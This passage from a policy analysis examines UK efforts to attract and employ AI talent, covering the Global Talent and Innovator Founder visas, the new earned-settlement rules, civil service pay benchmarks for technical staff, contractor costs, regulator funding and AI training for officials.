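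The £420,000 also doesn't measure the visa's own effect, because some of these people would have come as Skilled Workers if the Global Talent route had not existed. NCUB, which represents universities and businesses that work together, told the committee that the two routes overlap. The estimate leaves out any benefit to others from a researcher's discoveries, which is the main reason for wanting researchers. The visa may be worth much more or rather less than the estimate.

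The committee was much harsher about the Innovator Founder visa, which drew 517 applications in 2025. Most of the businesses performed poorly even after several years, and most of the founders had low incomes. The committee recommended abolishing the route or making it far more selective, with a wait of five years for permanent residence instead of three. In January, ministers had listed the route's expansion among their achievements. NCUB had been broadly positive about the visa, but the committee's verdict deserves more weight than NCUB's because the committee drew on evidence about what the businesses and their founders had earned.

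The record of this route also counts against Clifford's bet on a single founder. The organisations that approve applicants told the committee that they could predict some of the most successful businesses from the application but that many were impossible to spot. An investor would reply that one enormous success can pay for hundreds of failures, but the committee found that the route's successes did not make up for the rest. However, such founders are so rare that a route with a few hundred applications a year provides only weak evidence about the value of the bet.

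### The right to stay

On 2 November 2026 the government confirmed new rules on settlement, the right to live in Britain permanently. Most migrant workers could previously apply after five years. Under the new rules, set out in the Home Office's *Home Secretary unveils new rules for migrants settling in the UK* (2026), the wait depends largely on pay. *How earned settlement will affect UK research* (Salmon, 2026) gives the details that matter to researchers.

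| Wait | Who can settle |
|---|---|
| 3 years | People earning more than £125,000, and a "highest talent group" still to be defined |
| 5 years | People who earned more than £50,271 in at least three of the previous five years, and some public service workers |
| 10 years | Most other workers |
| 20 years or more | People who have broken immigration rules |

Applicants must also have a clean criminal record, good English, no debt to the state and a record of National Insurance contributions. The rules will apply to people already in Britain as well as to new arrivals. The first should take effect in January 2027, with more to follow that year and in 2028, according to Right to Remain's *Making sense of the government’s earned settlement plans* (2026).

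Settlement gives people access to benefits and social housing and opens a path to citizenship. In the Home Office's *A Fairer Pathway to Settlement* (2026), the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, argued that people should earn these rights by contributing rather than by waiting. She also wrote that Britain's openness would last only if the public could see that the system was under control. Her argument matters to anyone who wants more foreign researchers, because a public that has lost patience with immigration may not make an exception for them. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Routes to Settlement* (2026), the government told MPs that most of those affected could stay in the country and would only get the additional rights later.

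An AI engineer on £130,000 benefits from this system, since a Skilled Worker would otherwise wait five years. University researchers lose out. Salmon noted that many postdocs and technicians earn less than £50,271, and that the exemption for public service workers mostly does not cover them. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, told Mahmood that early-career researchers contribute to science whatever they earn. Stella Creasy, a Labour MP, asked whether the government expected the changes to help or harm the economy. Neither received a substantial answer, though Mahmood agreed to meet Onwurah.

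Waiting five more years on a temporary visa also adds £5,175 in health charges at 2025 rates, plus renewal fees, and a Skilled Worker needs a sponsor throughout. The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *Earned Settlement* (2026), a letter to Mahmood dated 3 December, raised the issues of the cost of prolonged temporary status and the effect on recruitment in higher education. The committee also asked how many people would have to wait ten years.

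The government dropped one proposal that had alarmed researchers, which could have made partners wait years longer to settle than the main visa holder. Couples who arrive together can now settle together, provided both meet the requirements. People on the Global Talent visa will probably keep their three-year route to settlement, but the Home Office made this subject to the Migration Advisory Committee's review. The committee's finding about low earners gives ministers a reason to exclude some visa holders from that route.

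The new rules therefore favour the established researchers a headhunter would pursue over junior academics who might go on to found companies. A postdoc who came to London today as Legg did, on a Skilled Worker visa and an ordinary university salary, would face a ten-year wait unless their pay rose.

Founders also need money, and Chatham House argued that scarce capital limits Britain's appeal, a problem that changes to the visa rules cannot fix. Sovereign AI has up to £500 million to invest in British AI companies, but many founders will still look to American investors, as DeepMind's did. Its early backers included Founders Fund, a venture capital firm in San Francisco, and Google bought the company in 2014.

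## Hiring AI experts into government

Clifford also wanted the state to employ more people who understand AI. His "Scan, Pilot, Scale" method for bringing AI into public services depends on them at every stage.

### Scan, Pilot, Scale

Scanning means keeping track of what AI can do and matching it to departments' problems. Clifford proposed an AI lead for each of the government's five missions and a central team to follow new products. To run a pilot, officials build a prototype quickly or buy one cheaply, test it and publish the results. They then spread the successful ones to other organisations, using central funding and reusable code.

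Minute, a tool that writes up meetings, has made some progress along this path. According to the UK government, it was supporting 1,000 officials in 22 councils by January 2026, and the housing department was turning it into a service for every council. Its use within those 22 councils was still limited, averaging about 45 officials in each.

An official who doesn't understand AI will struggle to tell whether a supplier's impressive demonstration would work on real case files. Someone has to design a test that the tool could fail, then judge whether a tool that succeeds in one council will also work in another. Coding agents have made prototypes much cheaper to build since Clifford wrote the plan. Departments can now produce more prototypes than they can properly assess, which probably makes this judgement more valuable.

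DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025), published eight days after the Action Plan, found that only 8% of government AI projects showed measurable benefits and only 16% had forecast their costs. The environment department had no permanent AI team, so it paid outside firms to develop its tools, then struggled to put them to use. Managing those firms also takes expertise. Markson (2025) reported in *Government 'lacks capability' to address long-standing digital procurement issues* that the government spends about £14 billion a year with technology suppliers, but only 15 of the 6,000 people in its commercial network managed them full time.

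### Recommendation 36

Clifford credited his hiring proposal to the Tony Blair Institute's 2024 paper *Governing in the Age of AI*. The institute wanted a special route into the civil service for people with AI skills, with a simpler application process and pay of at least 75% of the market rate. It also suggested two-way secondments with British AI companies. Clifford kept the pay minimum but left out the secondments. He added a technical career stream in the senior civil service and a technical screening process for applicants.

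The senior civil service covers the top grades, from deputy director upwards. Officials mostly reach it by managing people and budgets or by advising ministers, so a good engineer who wants promotion usually has to give up engineering. A technical stream would let engineers rise while still doing engineering, and would put more of them in charge of technical work. Laura Gilbert, who used to run the Incubator for AI (i.AI), told MPs that the people in charge were often career officials who had been "the director general of something else", according to *Rewiring the state* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of a Commons science committee report. In January 2025 only four of the 18 central government bodies that DSIT listed had a digital leader on their executive committee.

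Screening addresses the problem that some people who select candidates cannot judge technical ability. A panel of generalists may reject a good engineer who writes a dull application and hire a confident one who has never deployed a model. Engineers could instead set applicants a practical task and mark it. Witnesses told the science committee in March 2025 that technical hiring needed fixing, Computer Weekly reported in *Government needs to fix tech staff hiring process, says Whitehall's AI boss*.

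But screening does not attract more applicants, and a stricter test could leave more posts empty. About half of the civil service's recruitment campaigns for digital and data jobs failed in 2024, up from 22% in 2019. DSIT mainly blamed low pay. 70% of government bodies had difficulty hiring and keeping people with AI skills, according to Think Digital Partners' *Government faces uphill struggle with AI* (2025).

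Turnover is low, at between 6% and 15% a year, but DSIT suspected that this was partly a bad sign, because weak performers stay while the best people, who have little prospect of a large bonus or quick promotion, may leave. The average turnover rate does not show who left, so it cannot confirm or refute this.

### What 75% would mean

Clifford did not say which private salaries to use for the benchmark. DSIT's review compared civil service and private pay for eight digital roles, none of them specific to AI. The largest gap in pounds was for technical architects, who design how computer systems fit together. They earned £30,000, or 36%, less in the civil service.

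Those two figures imply a private salary of about £83,300 and a civil service salary of about £53,300. Three-quarters of the private salary is £62,500, so an architect would need a raise of about £9,200, or 17%, to reach Clifford's benchmark. The same calculation for all eight roles gives these results:

| Role | Civil service pay as a share of private pay | Approximate raise needed to reach 75% |
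|---|---|---|
| Technical architect | 64% | £9,200 |
| Business analyst | 63% | £7,800 |
| Product manager | 65% | £7,100 |
| Development operations engineer | 65% | £7,100 |
| Cyber specialist | 65% | £6,600 |
| Test engineer | 73% | £1,100 |
| Software developer | 90% | None |
| Infrastructure engineer | 91% | None |

The benchmark would therefore not have raised software developers' pay, at least on average. But these are national figures from before the latest pay changes, and they are a poor guide to the pay of people who build AI systems in London. If a London company would pay a senior AI engineer £150,000, the benchmark would be £112,500, more than twice what the average civil service architect earned. The engineer would still give up £37,500 a year by joining the government.

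Gilbert told MPs that salaries must be in a range where people "do not feel stupid for taking the job", and that younger people with a dream will work for less. She suggested "tours of duty", in which specialists join the government for a limited time. By the time she gave evidence, she had left i.AI to become head of AI for government at the Ellison Institute, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Digital centre of government* (2025).

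### The argument over pay

Like the government's original reply, the One Year On report did not mention the benchmark. The Treasury has reason to be cautious, because a special rate for AI engineers could lead government lawyers and accountants to ask for one too. Public sector staff cost £260 billion a year, according to the National Audit Office's *Effective government workforce planning is key*, so an extra 1% for everyone would cost £2.6 billion.

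A commentary in The Republic of Agora (2025) argued that the government cannot and should not match private pay, because that would raise public spending and possibly taxes. It pointed out that civil servants also get job security, good pensions and a better work-life balance. This is a good argument against matching private pay, but Clifford asked for three-quarters of it, and the commentary accepted that the government needs a realistic offer on pay.

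The proposal would also be cheap compared with the general pay bill. Raising 1,000 technical architects to the benchmark would cost about £9.2 million a year in salaries. DSIT found that the average digital contractor already cost the public sector £182,000 a year, against £61,000 for a permanent employee. Replacing one contractor with an employee would save enough to bring 13 architects up to the benchmark. The comparison is a little unfair because contractors may do more specialised work and they leave when a project ends, but a threefold difference leaves plenty of room for higher salaries.

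Emran Mian, then DSIT's most senior official, made a similar case to the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending. In May 2026 he estimated that departments could save £105.5 million a year by adopting the government's digital pay framework and replacing contractors with permanent staff, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). The framework lets departments pay people in hard-to-fill roles more, depending on their skills.

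Mian also described an obstacle that higher pay would not remove. Departments have limits on headcount as well as pay, and he wrote that they "may be unable to recruit permanent digital staff" even when they need them and have the money. They then hire contractors, whom they can sometimes pay from capital budgets, which are easier to get. Mian suggested exempting early-career programmes from the headcount limits, but this would not help departments hire senior AI experts.

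### Changes since January 2025

The closest thing to progress on the benchmark is a rise in the framework's pay rates. DSIT told MPs in October 2025 that it had raised them to market levels, but the Public Accounts Committee's *Government services* (2025) concluded that they still fell short in London and the South East. By May 2026, 36 organisations had adopted the framework. In a letter of 14 July, Mian (2026) promised further pay reforms by the last quarter of the 2026–27 financial year, but did not commit to 75% or any other figure.

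He also confirmed a target to raise digital, data and cyber staff from about 5% of the civil service to 10% by 2030. That would mean almost 30,000 more specialists if the civil service stayed the same size. Mian acknowledged that the government had no clear forecast of how many AI experts it would need. Departments could reach the target by hiring more project managers, although DSIT had already found that there were too many. Civil service digital teams have about two technical staff for every non-technical one, while the best private companies have four.

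The Government Digital Service, which runs most of these programmes, moved to the culture department when Burnham abolished DSIT, about a week after Mian's letter. The service cannot make other departments hire anyone or adopt the pay framework. The Public Accounts Committee had noticed this weakness in March 2025, when it questioned whether DSIT had enough leverage over the rest of the public sector. The committee also doubted that DSIT's reforms would close the skills gap "where previous attempts have failed", according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*.

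The government published its first four role descriptions for digital jobs in the senior civil service. It also told public bodies to put a digital leader on their executive committee and a digital expert on their board by the end of 2026. These changes should give technical leaders more influence, but four role descriptions fall far short of the career stream Clifford proposed. The science committee wanted the government to go further and appoint a chief digital officer with the rank of permanent secretary, the top civil service grade.

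Technical fellowships have brought in a few outsiders. In January 2026 the government announced a group of AI fellows who would spend a year building open-source tools for transport, national security and other public services. Meta paid $1 million for the programme, which the Alan Turing Institute runs. Of the five fellows named in the UK government's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, four came from universities and one from the Turing Institute. They are well qualified, but the Tony Blair Institute wanted an exchange with AI companies, which this scheme does not provide. Permanent teams will also have to maintain the fellows' tools after the year ends.

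CustomerFirst, a team set up in the same month to improve public services, drew its leaders from business. Tristan Thomas, formerly of the online bank Monzo, runs it, and its first co-chair was Greg Jackson, the head of Octopus Energy. Mian's July letter added a pilot scheme for experienced software developers returning to work after a long break. His list of programmes for 2026–27 did not include the technical screening process that Clifford asked for.

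The AI Security Institute's growth shows that the government can hire AI experts when it makes an exception. Most departments have neither its specialist recruiters nor its reputation among AI researchers.

### Regulators

Regulators need the same kind of expertise. The medicines regulator, for example, is testing how to regulate AI assistants that suggest diagnoses, and it needs staff who can find the flaws in them. In recommendation 25, Clifford asked the government to fund regulators' AI capabilities, some of which he considered urgent. He also wanted the departments responsible for the regulators to show where the money would come from. The government agreed to assess what regulators needed before the 2025 Spending Review. Its One Year On report listed a £3.6 million AI Capability Fund and the £8.9 million Regulators' Pioneer Fund. At DSIT's average cost for a permanent digital employee,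 £3.6 million would pay for 59 people for one year, shared among all the regulators that receive funding. That may be enough for training and a few trials, but not for lasting teams.

### Training existing civil servants

Most officials who use AI will never be specialists. WiredGov's *Upskill civil servants so they can effectively use artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that the Public Accounts Committee called in October 2025 for more AI training for the 290,000 civil servants who deliver services or support those who do. The committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, said they would not "become magically more productive" just because the government bought AI software, according to City AM's *MPs urge Whitehall to prioritise AI training as digital gap widens*.

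The government's Get Tech Certified programme offers civil servants free courses from technology companies. In its first three months it had 10,000 learners, who earned 1,132 certificates, though some may still have been studying. Courses taught by suppliers are an inexpensive way to learn how to use a product, but they don't prepare civil servants well to judge when not to buy it.

Two accelerator programmes give existing officials much more in-depth training, preparing them for advanced jobs in AI and data science. In the letter, Mian promised several groups of trainees in 2026–27 but did not say how many people they would include. The government also plans to train 2,000 digital apprentices by 2030 through the TechTrack scheme.

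The driver licensing agency, DVLA, has shown that a public body can train its own technical staff. It began building internal digital skills in 2015, and by January 2025 all its junior software and cloud engineers came through its own training programmes. DVLA is based in Swansea, far from London, where the government finds salaries hardest to match. Even so, trainees and graduates of the programmes made up only 13% of its digital staff after almost a decade.
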